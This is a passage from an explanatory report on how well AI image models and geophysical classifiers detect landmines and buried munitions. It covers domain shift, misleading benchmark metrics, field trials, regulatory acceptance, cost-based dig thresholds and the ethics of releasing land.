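| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 75.0% | 59.9% | 78.5% |
| RF-DETR-Large | 80.5% | 67.5% | 88.3% |

On the American photographs, 31 of the 35 versions missed more than half of the mines. All of these mines were at least partly visible, because the researchers labeled only those that a person could make out. YOLOv12-Small had the best overall score in Italy but found fewer than 40% of the mines in the United States. Larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones.

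The D-FINE model's results show why domain shift can be hard to notice in the field. Nearly all of its boxes on the American photographs were correct, but it missed 64% of the mines. A deminer who checked only the boxed locations would have found few false alarms and had little reason to suspect that the model was missing mines elsewhere.

RF-DETR-Large did best of the 35 models in the new setting, a set of American photographs. A demining organisation could reasonably start with it, but should not assume that it will find two-thirds of the mines in another country, because a different set of photographs might have favoured a different model. Terrain, vegetation, camera angle and the appearance of the mines all changed at once, so the study cannot show which of them caused the drop in performance.

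Lekhak and colleagues also corrected the original dataset's labels. Checking it frame by frame, they found visible mines without labels and labels on empty ground. Judged against the corrected version, the original labels had properly marked only 51% of the mines in the Italian photographs. In the American set, the codes for the two types of mine were swapped. Correcting the codes alone raised the average score of five YOLO models there from about 10% to 35%, so much of the apparent failure on new terrain was due to a clerical error. Even with corrected labels throughout, the same models did much worse on the new terrain, averaging 42.9% on the American test compared with 87.5% on the Italian one.

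The drop was even larger at Binghamton University. Karwandyar, Pingel and Nikulin (2026), in *Deep Learning and Multiview-Based Detection of Scatterable PFM-1 Landmines*, trained two YOLO models, then tested them on new photographs of an inert mine and painted 3D-printed replicas. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing* that the model trained only on PFM-1 images found 93% of the mines in the ordinary test but 24% in the new photographs. The other model, also trained on a large public collection of pictures of everyday objects, fell from 85% to 14%.

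The model's boxes were still correct 80% of the time. If the new photographs had shown 100 mines, it would have marked 14 of them and raised three or four false alarms. Someone checking those 17 or 18 boxes would have had no reason to suspect that it had missed the other 86 mines.

The ordinary test was easier because its photographs came from the same collection as the training images, with similar backgrounds and lighting. Models can also learn accidental features of the test objects. The inert PFM-1 had a Cyrillic letter cut into it to mark it as a training device, which live mines do not have, and Rock-Torcivia reports that the researchers suspected their model had learned to recognise it. Pingel told her that he repeatedly sees models score 80 or 90% without a separate test and then fall short when somebody runs them.

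The obvious remedy is to retrain the model on photographs from the place where it will work. The British Army tried this at a base in Essex, where testers laid out dozens of replica mines and munitions on varied terrain over several weeks, and soldiers used AI tools to find them in drone data. *Drones using AI to spot explosive dangers and help keep soldiers safe*, an April 2026 press release from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), says the trial showed that models can be retrained rapidly for new threats and environments. It calls the trial a success but gives no detection rate or count of false alarms, so it is unclear how many replicas the retrained models missed.

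Photographs from real minefields can also help. UNDP's *AI for demining* (2025) reports that about 50 participants at a UNDP event in Kyiv in July 2025 trained models on some 30,000 field images from HALO and another organisation, UADamage. Such images show the soil, vegetation and debris of real minefields, which a university lawn doesn't have. But their labels are less reliable, because testers know where they put a replica, while annotators can miss a real mine. The model is then trained to treat the missed mine as harmless ground.

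### Why a benchmark score is not a clearance rate

Many papers summarise a model's performance as mean average precision, or mAP. A box drawn by the model usually counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. Researchers lower the model's confidence threshold step by step and plot the share of boxes that are correct against the share of mines found. The area under this curve is the average precision for one type of mine, and the mean over all types is the mAP.

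An mAP score averages over many thresholds, whereas a survey team uses one, so a model with an mAP of 0.9 does not necessarily find 90% of mines. On the American photographs in SULAND_v2, the medium version of YOLOv12 had an mAP of 0.519 but found only 34.7% of the mines at the threshold the researchers had set on Italian photographs. With a lower threshold, it would have found more of the American mines.

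The score is also based on labels, while clearance depends on how many mines are found. In a dataset made from video, the same mine may appear in many frames, so 12,433 labels do not stand for 12,433 mines. Researchers can also label only what they can see in the photographs, so buried mines, which clearance must cover too, do not count as misses.

Suppose a field holds 100 mines, 40 of them visible from above. Even a perfect model would miss the other 60. A model that finds 85% of visible mines will find 34. If its rate drops to 40% because conditions in the field differ from those in its training data, it will find 16. Its published score would be the same in both cases.

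Another common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen target gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of background. When targets are very rare, AUC can be high even if most alarms are false. Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning and Statistical Target Detection Methods for PFM-1 Landmine Detection*, tested five methods on a hyperspectral drone image in which seven PFM-1 mines took up 248 of about 5.9 million pixels. The matched filter had an AUC of 0.994 but an average precision of 0.043, because almost all of the image was background. A method that wrongly flagged only 1% of that background would produce about 59,000 false pixels, so even if it caught every mine pixel, more than 99% of the pixels it flagged would be false.

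Some of the worst false alarms in the full scene came from markers the survey team had put down to align the map. When the researchers cropped the scene to the part with the PFM-1 mines, which a demining team could not do in a real minefield, the average precision of another method rose from 0.163 to 0.744.

The researchers' own neural network had the highest average precision, at 0.814 against 0.691 for the next method. They credit it with "superior generalization", but they trained it on five of the mines and tested it on the other two in the same image. The result supports their argument that AUC alone is misleading, but it is little evidence that the network would work in another field.

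HALO's results come from real minefields, but the published figure is vague. Reuters' *Man, machine and AI combine in battle to clear Ukraine of mines* (2026) gives "around 70% accuracy" for the charity's efforts to train systems to identify mines and other explosive remnants in drone images. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, retelling the story, reported "up to 70%". Reuters does not explain what the percentage measures. If it is the share of visible mines that the software finds, the software misses about three in ten. If it is the share of the software's detections that are correct, it doesn't measure misses. It could also be mean average precision (mAP), or the share of photographs that the software classifies correctly. None of these would be a clearance rate. HALO could make the figure much more useful by publishing the number of known items in the test, how many the software found,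 and how HALO knew about the ones it missed.

### Finding minefields and ranking areas

A model that misses most mines can still find a minefield. Suppose it detects each visible mine with a probability of 14%, the worse of the two Binghamton results. If 20 mines lie scattered on the surface, the chance that it detects at least one is 1 − 0.86²⁰, or about 95%. This figure is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that the misses are independent, whereas long grass or poor light could hide all 20 mines at once.

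This makes the method well suited to scatterable mines, which tend to lie on the surface in large numbers. Karwandyar describes the Binghamton system as a first pass to determine whether a place might be a suspected hazardous area. Her team also mapped the density of detections, because a cluster is better evidence of a minefield than a single detection, which may be a leaf. The HALO Trust's *Artificial intelligence to help accelerate landmine clearance* similarly describes aerial imagery as a way to survey huge areas broadly, so that the charity's staff can work out which parts need meticulous clearance by hand or machine.

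A photograph of a mine is useful even if the software missed many others. Once a person has confirmed it, surveyors have direct evidence of contamination and know where to send a team first. They can also use it to draw the boundary of the hazardous area more accurately, although mines beyond the last detection may be buried or hidden. According to Columbia News' *Drones, geophysics and artificial intelligence*, the researcher Jasper Baur considered 90% detection of one type of mine "not good enough". He saw the technology as useful mainly for finding the edges of minefields and most of their contents, so that deminers could finish the job.

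When the software finds nothing, that is stronger evidence of a clear field if the suspected mines are numerous and visible. Suppose surveyors think a field is equally likely to have 20 visible mines or none. At the detection rate above, a blank result reduces the probability that the field is mined from 50% to about 5%. If they instead suspect a single visible mine, the probability falls only to 46%. If they suspect buried mines, it stays at 50%, because the photographs would look the same either way.

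Ranking areas by the number of detections has the same weakness. Fields with mines on bare ground will rank highest, while an old minefield whose mines have sunk into the soil will rank as low as land that was never mined. Programmes can reduce this risk by also using accident records, military maps and local people's accounts to rank areas, and by recording where vegetation hid the ground from the camera.

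The risk is greatest if surveyors treat a blank result as a reason to cancel land without a search. The SULAND_v2 study by Lekhak and colleagues covers only visible mines, and they say their results do not support using such software alone to declare an area safe. Where mines may be buried, someone would still have to search the ground with a sensor that can detect them, even if the camera-based model were perfect.

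## Can a classifier decide which buried metal to leave in the ground?

Cameras miss buried munitions, and sensors that detect buried metal also pick up a lot of harmless scrap. On former military ranges in the United States, crews typically excavate hundreds of pieces of metal for every munition they recover, according to *Geophysical Classification for Munitions Response* (2014) by the Interstate Technology & Regulatory Council (ITRC), a state-led group that writes guidance for environmental regulators. Digging up harmless scrap may account for as much as 75% of the cost of a clean-up, according to a Defense Science Board study cited in *The UXO Classification Demonstration at Former Camp Butner, NC* (Cazares, Tuley and Ayers, 2011).

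A classifier that recognised the scrap could save most of that work. The Environmental Security Technology Certification Program (ESTCP), part of the US Department of Defense, tested such classifiers on real ranges from 2007 to 2017. In these American land trials, mentioned earlier, crews dug up every detected object, including those the classifiers had labelled as scrap.

### From a magnetic pulse to a dig list

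In advanced geophysical classification, crews first survey the whole site and record the position of every metal signal above a set strength. They then return to each signal and hold a more advanced sensor still above it for 30 to 90 seconds.

The sensor works by electromagnetic induction. Current in a transmit coil produces a magnetic field, and when the current stops, the collapsing field drives eddy currents through any metal below. Those currents create a weaker field, and receive coils record how it fades over the next few thousandths of a second. The EM61-Mk2 cart, long the standard instrument, transmits in one direction and takes readings at four moments as the field fades. The MetalMapper, one of the advanced sensors, has three transmit coils at right angles and seven receivers that each measure the field in three directions.

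Software then fits a physical model to the readings. In the simplest model, the transmitted field *H* turns the object into a small magnet of strength *m*, where

*m* = *P* × *H*.

Both *H* and *m* have a direction as well as a size, so *P*, the object's polarizability, is a three-by-three matrix. The software adjusts its estimates of the object's position, orientation and polarizability until the model matches the readings as closely as possible. This gives three curves, one for each of the object's axes, that show the polarizability falling as the currents die out.

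Large objects have high curves, and thick metal walls make the curves fall more slowly. A shell is round in cross-section, so it has one high curve for its length and two lower, almost identical curves for its width. A torn fragment usually has three different curves. *Continued Discrimination Demonstration Using Advanced EMI Models at Live UXO Sites* (Shubitidze, 2018) found that three different sensors gave matching curves for the same objects, which suggests that the curves depend on the object rather than the sensor.

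Next, the software compares the curves with a library of known munitions and scores how well they match. Analysts also look for groups of similar objects that might be an unexpected type of munition, and have a crew dig up a few examples. Shubitidze's team, which developed one of the more advanced models, used up to about 10% of the objects at a site for this kind of training. Finally, an analyst looks at the curves and can overrule the score, for instance when noise has distorted them, so the "classifier" is both the software and a person.

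The analysts produce a list of all detected objects, ranked by how likely each is to be a target and divided into five categories.

| Category | Meaning | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot analyse | The data are too poor to extract features | Dig |
| Training set | Analysts needed to know what the object was | Dig |
| Likely target | The features resemble those of a munition | Dig |
| Cannot decide | The features are ambiguous | Dig |
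| Likely clutter | The features do not resemble those of a munition | Leave |

The dig threshold is the line between "cannot decide" and "likely clutter", so crews dig up any object the analysts cannot classify. This rule mattered at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, where a contractor classified objects in dense woodland. SERDP-ESTCP, the joint name under which ESTCP and a sister research programme publish, reported that the analysts put four blind seeds and seven of the 26 other targets in the "cannot decide" category. If they had been forced to choose between target and clutter, they would have had to guess at all 11.

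### Digging up what the classifier dismissed

The 2010 demonstration at Camp Butner, a Second World War training camp in North Carolina, was typical of the design. ESTCP chose 4.4 acres (1.8 hectares) of grassland where troops had fired shells of many sizes, from 37 mm to 155 mm. At the two earlier demonstration sites, analysts could separate munitions from scrap largely by size. They could not rely on size at Butner because the 37 mm shells were about as big as the scrap.

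Native munitions, those already in the ground before the test, are rare even on a firing range. Crews had found none in the first test area, at Camp Sibert in Alabama, and only 44 in ten acres at the second, Camp San Luis Obispo in California. ESTCP therefore had 160 inert targets, most of them 37 mm shells, buried at Butner as blind seeds. The EM61 survey then picked up 2,304 signals. Analysts ranked the detected objects, and the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) scored their lists against what the crews dug up.

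*Live-Site UXO Classification Demonstrations* (Cazares, Ayers and Tuley, 2017) reports that IDA scored 538 lists in this way, from 22 organisations using 11 instruments at 19 demonstrations, although its site-by-site figures add up to 528. The lists amount to far fewer independent tests, because the total includes intermediate lists and many lists rank the same objects from the same data. At Butner, two of the eight teams did their analysis after ESTCP had released the ground truth. More than half of the lists come from the first five demonstrations, so the total is weaker evidence about the harder sites that followed.

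Even so, this is much better evidence than a clearance project can provide, because IDA could count the detected targets that a classifier dismissed.

### What the best lists achieved

By 2011, most organisations at most sites could put every target above the threshold for digging while leaving more than 70% of the clutter in the ground, according to the 2017 summary by Cazares and colleagues. Cazares and Bartel, writing later at the same institute, date this to 2012 and claim it for "many" sites instead of most. Neither version gives the number of targets, so it would be wrong to read either as a detection rate.

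 Individual sites give a better idea.

At Butner, the most advanced models kept every target above the threshold while rejecting 92% of the clutter with MetalMapper data and 95% with data from TEMTADS, a sensor with a five-by-five array of coils. Simpler models sometimes gave worse results with the same data. Analyses of data from the older EM61 cart either dismissed many targets or saved few digs. Commercial geophysicists with little experience of classification did better than the research groups that had trained them, which is encouraging because contractors would have to use the method. The researchers may have done worse because they spread their time over too many kinds of analysis.

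At Camp Beale in California, a site with trees, slopes and small munitions, ITRC calculates that proper classification would have cut needless digs by 78%, from 1,310 to 285. SERDP-ESTCP reports that classification with each of three portable sensors kept all the targets there on the dig list and rejected more than 80% of the clutter. Another dig list, which Cazares and Bartel use as an example, included all of the more than 70 targets, with 234 false alarms. Digging everything would have produced almost 600. The list rejected only about 61% of the clutter, but it would still have saved crews from digging more than 350 holes.

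Even with a perfect score on 160 targets, a classifier could dismiss nearly one target in 50, because the one-sided 95% lower bound on its detection rate is 98.1%. Training digs weaken the evidence a little further, because the targets among them count as found even though analysts learn what they are before finishing the list. On one list from the Spencer Artillery Range in Tennessee, 14 of the 71 targets were training digs.

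Using a simple cost model, ITRC estimates that a fixed budget will clear roughly twice the area if analysts can confidently leave 75% of the detected objects in the ground. A rough calculation gives a similar result. If digging up clutter takes 75% of the budget, avoiding three-quarters of those digs would save about 56% of the total, and the same money would cover about 2.3 times the area. The extra measurements and analysis would use up part of the saving.

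### Which targets the classifiers missed

Some lists dismissed targets. The 2017 summary plots these lists separately, with open symbols, and shows how much clutter each would have rejected with the best threshold chosen in hindsight. A reader who overlooks the symbols could easily mistake a list that left a munition in the ground for a success.

In an account of eleven sites, Shubitidze investigates several of the misses. Shubitidze is a developer with an interest in the method, but IDA scored the lists. One missed target, in the wooded part of the Spencer range, was a short piece of steel pipe, a standard stand-in for a small shell, lying among four pieces of scrap. Two sets of analysts, working with data from different sensors, both ranked it as clutter.

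The software had modelled the readings as coming from one, two and then three buried objects, but there were five. A small piece of scrap distorted the curves, so the two that should have been almost identical no longer matched. After the excavation, the team tried again with four, five and six objects, and only the six-object version produced curves that matched the pipe. Shubitidze concludes that the model could recognise a small target surrounded by clutter. It could, but the team tried six objects only once it knew there was a target. Trying six objects for every signal would give each pile of scrap more chances to match a munition by accident, and would probably add false alarms.

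The Butner test was unlikely to reveal this weakness. Its planners put every seed well away from other metal, at least 2.4 metres for a 37 mm shell, because earlier studies had found objects close together hard to separate. Real shells can lie close to scrap. Later demonstrations placed some seeds closer to clutter, which made their results more realistic and probably worse.

At Camp Ellis in Illinois, the missed target was a rifle grenade with part of its head missing. One sensor's data included only three rifle grenades and the other's only two, and they differed in size or shape. The damaged one looked more like the harmless rocket motors on the site. It ranked 213th in an early version of one list, but the analysts moved it down to 412th in the final version, below the threshold. As at Spencer, the lists from both sensors missed the same target, so agreement between them did not guarantee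 that an object was safe to leave in the ground.

The two misses at Waikoloa, Hawaii, began with poor measurements in iron-rich volcanic soil. In one, the crew had placed the sensor 43 cm to one side of a mortar round, and the soil's response swamped the metal's. In the other, a piece of pipe was 28 cm from the centre of the sensor, normally close enough, but the nearest receiver had failed. With a check in the field, the crew could have caught both problems and measured again.

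Shubitidze also reports how much clutter the lists would have rejected if the threshold had been low enough to include every target.

| Site and sensor | Targets missed | Clutter rejected at the chosen threshold | Clutter rejected with no targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer woods, TEMTADS | 1 of 71 | 91% | 26% |
| Spencer woods, MPV (hand-held) | 1 of 71 | 86% | 41% |
| Camp Ellis, MetalMapper | 1 | 88% | 82.5% |
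| Camp Ellis, TEMTADS | 1 | 84% | 63% |
| Fort Ord, MetalMapper | 3 of 398 | 76% | 47% |

At Camp Ellis, the grenade was just below the threshold on the MetalMapper list, and a slightly more cautious analyst would have caught it. At Spencer, the pipe was so far down the TEMTADS list that reaching it would have meant digging up about three-quarters of the clutter.

Small munitions were hardest to classify when the scrap around them had the same size and shape. Goggin, Atkinson and Gamey (2018), in *Live Site Classification Demonstration*, describe such a case at a former ammunition plant near Joliet, Illinois, where workers had once destroyed munitions by burning and detonation. Many of the targets were small fuzes, which gave sensor readings much like those of fragments. The demonstration produced two lists, neither of which would be much use to a clean-up team. A largely automated list rejected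 only 22% of the clutter, and the report states in one place that it missed no targets and in another that it had 95% detection. When an analyst adjusted the list by hand, it rejected 65% of the clutter but also dismissed about 10% of the targets.

The same company had used the method at the Southwestern Proving Ground in Arkansas, where it rejected about 87% of the clutter without missing a target. Human judgement did harm at the other site but helped in Arkansas, where some small, deep targets were on the dig list only because an analyst had added them by hand.

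At other sites, the classifier found all the targets but avoided too little digging to save money. Fort Rucker in Alabama had rocket motors that crews needed to remove and rocket debris that resembled them. Shubitidze's team missed none of the targets but rejected only 43% of the clutter, and concluded that digging everything up would have been cheaper. The same was true at New Boston Air Force Station in New Hampshire, where about 70% of the objects were targets, so there were few needless digs to avoid.

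Fort Ord in California had a great deal of buried metal, so ESTCP set a narrower main goal, to find large munitions such as 155 mm shells down to a depth of 60 cm. Shubitidze's dig list included all of them and left out 90% of the clutter. A second goal was to classify 99% of all targets correctly, including small ones. The team met it by classifying 395 of 398 correctly, so a result that met the programme's standard would have left three targets in the ground. Another contractor's analysts also put every large munition on the dig list, although they assigned one 155 mm shell to the smaller class. Their list for small munitions included a high percentage of clutter. Looking only for large shells can be a sensible use of a limited budget, but the land still needs some other protection against the small ones.

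### Objects that never reached the list

A classifier can rank only the objects that a sensor has detected. When crews used the MetalMapper for the initial survey at Butner, it failed to detect two of the 160 seeds. Both were 37 mm shells at a depth of 30 cm, and their signals fell below the detection threshold, so even a perfect classifier would have left them in the ground. The chance that a munition ends up on the dig list is the chance of detecting it multiplied by the chance of then classifying it correctly.

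The older EM61 cart detected all 160 seeds, while the other sensor missed two. The difference was not statistically significant, but Cazares and colleagues say in their Butner report that the two misses would have troubled stakeholders in a real clean-up. If both sensors had missed a native shell, the scoring would not have penalized any list for it.

Even for detected objects, the ground truth was sometimes incomplete. At Waikoloa, the excavation crew first checked each position with a hand-held metal detector. If it gave no signal, the crew recorded "no contact" and did not dig. Shubitidze disputes five of these records because the classification sensor's data closely matched 37 mm shells or a 60 mm mortar round. Either the crew recorded the results wrongly, or its detector failed in the magnetic soil and munitions may have been left in the ground. The same soil had also disturbed the classification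 sensor, so its data do not settle the matter, though digging at the five spots would have.

Scores also depend on what the organisers count as a target. At New Boston, 48 of the objects that ESTCP labelled as debris were 20 mm projectiles. They lay deeper than the test's 15 cm limit, so leaving them in the ground would not have counted as a miss.

### How regulators came to accept the method

ESTCP involved regulators before it had any results. At Butner, state regulators, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Army Corps of Engineers sat on an advisory group that helped design the test. The group pointed out that 105 mm shells often lose their fuzes, which can still explode, so ESTCP included 24 fuzes or replicas among the seeds. The group also helped set the depths. The regulators could then see how the classifiers handled the objects that worried them. Cazares and Bartel call the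 demonstrations "key to obtaining regulatory approval" and to commercial use.

By 2014, ITRC was telling regulators that the method needed no additional approval, but that they should help set a project's objectives and agree to its quality checks. It recommends a pilot study at some sites. Crews plant many blind seeds in a small part of the site, classify everything they detect there, and then dig it all up. If the classifier does well, they can use it on the rest of the land. At others, ITRC accepts data from a similar site instead. This saves money, but someone has to judge which differences in soil, scrap and munitions matter.

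ITRC also lists conditions in which the method works poorly or not at all, including dense scrap, many types of munition, magnetic soil, steep ground and nearby power lines. The demonstrations mostly involved shells, rockets and grenades, and the few grams of metal in a plastic mine would give the model a much weaker signal to classify. The results therefore don't justify leaving detected metal in the ground in a minefield like those in Herat.

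Companies now need accreditation for Defense Department clean-ups. Goggin and colleagues reported in 2018 that 11 companies had it, and that each person doing the work also had to demonstrate competence. A2LA, one of the accrediting bodies, still described the scheme as current in July 2025. Assessors examine a company's quality system at its home office, and the company then demonstrates the method over five days at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. It must later pass two-day renewal visits.

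Whether a company uses the method depends on the site. Goggin and colleagues estimate that it saves 30 to 50% per object when the munitions look very different from the scrap, the site has more than about 400 signals per acre, and analysts can reject about 80% of the clutter. On harder sites, it may cost more than digging everything up.

Accreditation is evidence that a company can carry out the method, but not that the method will work on a particular range. Aberdeen was one of the standardised test sites that ESTCP used before 2007, and ESTCP moved to real ranges partly because results from such sites did not always carry over. A company could pass at Aberdeen and then work on a range like Joliet, where fuzes look like fragments. A pilot study on the range itself, with every dismissed object dug up, would give the regulator a much better idea of what the classifier would leave behind.

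## Where should the line between alarm and no alarm be set?

A slightly lower threshold would have caught the grenade at Camp Ellis, but a threshold low enough to catch the pipe at Spencer would have meant digging up most of the scrap. Whether either change was worth making depends on the cost of digging each hole and the harm a missed munition would do.

Suppose it costs $100 to dig up a signal, and a mine left in the ground does $1 million of harm. (Both figures are invented.) If *p* is the probability that the signal is a mine, leaving it has an expected cost of *p* × $1,000,000. Digging costs $100 whatever turns up. Digging is therefore cheaper when

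*p* > cost of investigating ÷ cost of a miss = 100 ÷ 1,000,000,

which is 1 in 10,000. Nearly all the objects just above that line will be scrap, but digging them up is still worth the money.

The cost of a miss depends on how likely the missed mine is to hurt someone. If an accident costs $1 million but only one in ten missed mines causes an accident, the average miss costs $100,000 and the line rises to 1 in 1,000. Deminers should therefore dig on weaker evidence beside a school than on a slope that nobody climbs.

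The same sensor reading can also justify an alarm in one minefield and not in another. In HALO's HSTAMIDS trial in Cambodia, one metal signal in 254 came from a mine or other ordnance. In Herat it was one in 32,841. At the invented prices, a Cambodian team should dig unless scrap is at least 40 times likelier than a mine to produce the radar reading. A team in Herat should dig only if a mine is more than three times likelier than scrap to produce it. Without radar, the Herat team would have to leave every signal in the ground under this rule, unless a missed mine cost more than about $3.3 million. An anti-tank mine under a full minibus could easily do that much harm.

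### Why programmes fix a detection rate instead

Testers rarely have enough data to use this rule directly. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 dismissed objects are hazards, they would have to dig up about 30,000 of them and find no hazards. The whole survey at Camp Butner picked up 2,304 signals. If a classifier had dismissed 2,000 of them and all had been scrap, the chance that a similar object was a munition could still have been as high as 1 in 670, at the same confidence level.

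Breast screening has produced one of the few data sets large enough to measure rare misses. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women in Germany whose mammograms went through software made by Vara. The software tagged 262,055 of the examinations as normal. Radiologists read them anyway and found 45 cancers, about one in 5,800. A sample of 1,000 of these "normal" examinations would have included none of those cancers about 84% of the time. The true number is probably higher than 45, because cancers that the radiologists also missed would be found only later.

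HALO's MINEHOUND teams in Cambodia did even better by this measure. They found no mines among roughly 609,000 signals marked as clutter, which puts the upper bound on the proportion of mines among such signals at about 1 in 200,000, assuming the crews would have noticed one. But they had to excavate all 609,000 to establish this. The figure is also an average over every dismissed signal, whereas the rule concerns the doubtful ones near the threshold, where mines are more likely.

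A programme also can't assume that the software's score is a probability. A score of 0.0001 may mean only that the object ranks near the bottom of the list. Engineers can rescale scores to match observed frequencies, but only if they have observed enough hazards among the low-scoring objects. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that rescaling also rarely changes the order in which objects rank. A mine that ranks below most of the scrap will therefore usually stay there.

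Programmes therefore usually choose a detection rate first and then look for the method with the fewest false alarms at that rate. At Fort Ord, for example, ESTCP's goal was to classify 99% of the targets correctly. One of Rabie and Basto's research questions is likewise how to reduce false alarms "without compromising the probability of detection". Setting a detection rate doesn't require anyone to decide how much a life is worth, and testers can use a few hundred planted targets to check whether a method meets it.

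Fixing the detection rate still puts an implicit price on a missed mine. Suppose a programme sets its radar for the Cambodian minefield, valuing each miss at $1 million, then uses the same setting in Herat. The detection rate stays the same if the mines and soil are alike. But mines are about 130 times rarer among the signals in Herat, so digging up the doubtful signals there makes sense only if a missed mine costs about $130 million. The managers may have good reasons to pay that much, but they could not see from the detection rate alone that they were doing so.

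### The danger to deminers

Digging is dangerous as well as expensive. Rabie and Basto found that most recorded deminer deaths happened while signals were being investigated by hand. According to GICHD's *Mine Action Central Repository of Accidents (MACRA)* (2024), these records come from a repository to which operators contribute their own data. Operators do not report everything. Byline Times' *Forty-three percent of deminer deaths not recorded by employers* (2021) reports that the charity Action on Armed Violence counted at least 112 charity deminers killed at work since 2005.

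An older database, DDAS, shows a similar pattern. In *Three major failings of the ICBL*, Smith describes collecting records of about 1,100 deminers hurt or killed in accidents, mostly by visiting offices and asking for the reports. Accidents during excavation are by far the most common, followed by those in which a deminer steps on a missed mine. According to the DDAS website, almost two-thirds of accidents between 2005 and 2010 happened during excavation. The two databases are not independent, though. Smith complains that the GICHD copied his records into its earlier system and cut a 2,000-word report to 25 words, some of them wrong. The GICHD later moved that system's records into the present repository.

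According to DDAS, in most excavation accidents the deminer was digging on top of a real mine after a detector signal, so even a perfect classifier would have sent deminers to those mines. Adding the risk of these accidents to the threshold rule hardly moves the line, because the risk arises only when the object is a mine. If digging sets off one mine in 1,000 and each explosion costs $1 million, the extra expected cost of digging up an object at the line, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a mine, is ten cents.

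False alarms also endanger deminers indirectly, by making careful work tedious. The safe method is to dig in from the side and expose the mine without pressing on its top, which Smith calls slow. HALO's deminers, as described earlier, began to dig harder after thousands of harmless signals. Deminers also complain that their visors steam up and are too heavy to wear for long. Among accidents where Smith's records show that the deminer had a visor, it was raised or not worn in more than 40%. With fewer holes to dig, a deminer could take longer over each one and might keep the visor down. This would probably save lives, but accident records cannot show how many because they do not count the digs that ended safely.

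The larger toll probably falls on people who live near uncleared mines. Lekhak reports in *Researchers are combining drones and AI to make removing land mines faster* that mines killed 1,945 people and injured 4,325 in 2024, 90% of them civilians. Many of these casualties were in countries at war, where faster classification would not have helped, so slow clearance does not account for the whole figure. Still, every hour a team spends on scrap delays its work on the next field.

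### Twenty hectares and 10,000 digs

Suppose a programme has 20 hectares of suspected land, with one mine and 2,000 detected objects in each hectare, and enough money this year for 10,000 digs. It can dig up every object in each hectare it enters, or it can use a classifier and dig up only the 30% of objects flagged as possible mines, which include 98% of the actual mines.

| | Dig everything | Dig 30% |
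|---|---|---|
| Digs per hectare | 2,000 | 600 |
| Hectares released | 5 | 16.7 |
| Mines removed | 5 | 16.3 |
| Mines left in marked land | 15 | 3.3 |
| Mines left in released land | 0 | 0.33 |

(The example counts only the cost of digging, which is why the gain is larger than in ITRC's cost model, and it assumes that full digging misses nothing.)

The classifier removes more than three times as many mines. It also leaves an average of 0.33 mines in land that people now believe is safe, or about one mine for every three programmes that use it this way.

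A mine in released land is more dangerous than one in marked land, because people plough and let their children play there. In this example, it would have to be 35 times as likely to hurt someone as a mine in marked land before the classifier did more harm than full digging. At a detection rate of 90%, that figure drops to seven. A perfect score on 28 planted targets, the minimum in CEN's protocol, does not rule out a rate that low. Showing a rate of at least 98% would take 149 targets without a miss.

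The comparison also covers only one year. With the same budget every year, full digging would finish all 20 hectares in four years, while the classifier would finish in about 14 months but leave 0.4 of a mine behind for good. Over those four years, uncleared mines would add up to 40 mine-years of danger under full digging (an average of 10 mines for four years) and 12 under the classifier. The mines left behind would take 70 years to cancel the classifier's 28 mine-year advantage if they were no more dangerous than those in marked land, but only 14 years if they were five times as dangerous. Mines can last that long, as those HALO's teams found in Herat in 2012 and 2013 had been there since the 1980s.

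But the classifier would save 28,000 digs, enough to treat another 47 hectares in the same way. The case for using it is therefore much stronger in a country with many minefields left to clear than in one that is about to finish its last.

### Total harm and the people who were told it was safe

Someone who cares only about total harm will choose the classifier whenever the results resemble those of the first year. Full digging leaves 15 mines in uncleared land, and a family that needs the land may farm it despite the warning signs. Deaths from those mines would count as much as the death of a farmer on released land. Leaving land uncleared is also a decision, even if no one formally signs off on it. UN News' *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (2025) reports 6,279 casualties from mines and explosive remnants of war in 2024, and Norwegian People's Aid's *New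 Data Shows Thousands of Civilians Killed and Injured by Landmines* gives a preliminary count of more than 5,000 for 2025.

Most village families would probably choose the classifier if they were asked before knowing which of the 20 hectares would be theirs. Under full digging, a family would have a 75% chance of still having a mined field at the end of the year. With the classifier, it would have a 17% chance of a field still marked as mined and a 1.7% chance of a mine in a field the family believes is clear.

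The opposing argument is that the lives the programme saved in other villages do not excuse what it did to the farmer who steps on a mine left in her field. Before the clearance, she knew the field was dangerous and could keep her children out of it. She gave up that protection because the programme told her the field was safe, although it had detected the mine and decided not to dig. The programme did not put the mines in the other 15 hectares, and it never told anyone there to stop being careful. The farmer never agreed to carry the risk for the people in those villages.

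Smith takes this side when he argues that pressure for speed compromises the safety of both deminers and the people who use the land afterwards, though he was criticizing the general demand for yearly gains in efficiency, not classifiers. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the yearly report of the ICBL-CMC, also lists clearing and destroying all emplaced landmines among the campaign's goals.

Full digging cannot fulfil that promise either, since a conventional team would have missed the corroded mine at Ou Tameng. If the duty to the farmer forbade any risk, no land could be released. The duty is more convincing if it requires a programme to be honest about leaving detected objects in the ground, and to keep the estimated risk low enough to defend to the people who will live with it.

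The duty is a weaker reason for leaving the other fields untouched. A programme could run the classifier over the 16.7 hectares, remove the likely mines and keep the signs up until crews had time to dig up the rest. That would remove the same 16.3 mines in the first year without misleading anyone. Families would wait longer for their land. Some would go in anyway, but they would face far fewer mines.

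### Letting the system decline to decide

A classifier can call an object a mine, call it scrap, or decline to decide and pass it on, as the analysts at Redstone did with their "cannot decide" category. Rabanser and Papernot describe a selective classifier as a classifier combined with a confidence score. The system answers if the score reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains. A classifier that is right 90% of the time could in principle answer for 90% of the objects without error, if it abstained on exactly those it would have got wrong. Real systems fall short of this because they make some of their errors with high confidence.

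*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes three ways to choose the threshold for abstaining. Developers can assign penalties to errors and abstentions, fix the share of cases that the system must decide and minimise its errors, or fix an acceptable error rate and let the system decide as many cases as it can. The third is closest to the practice of fixing a detection rate for mines.

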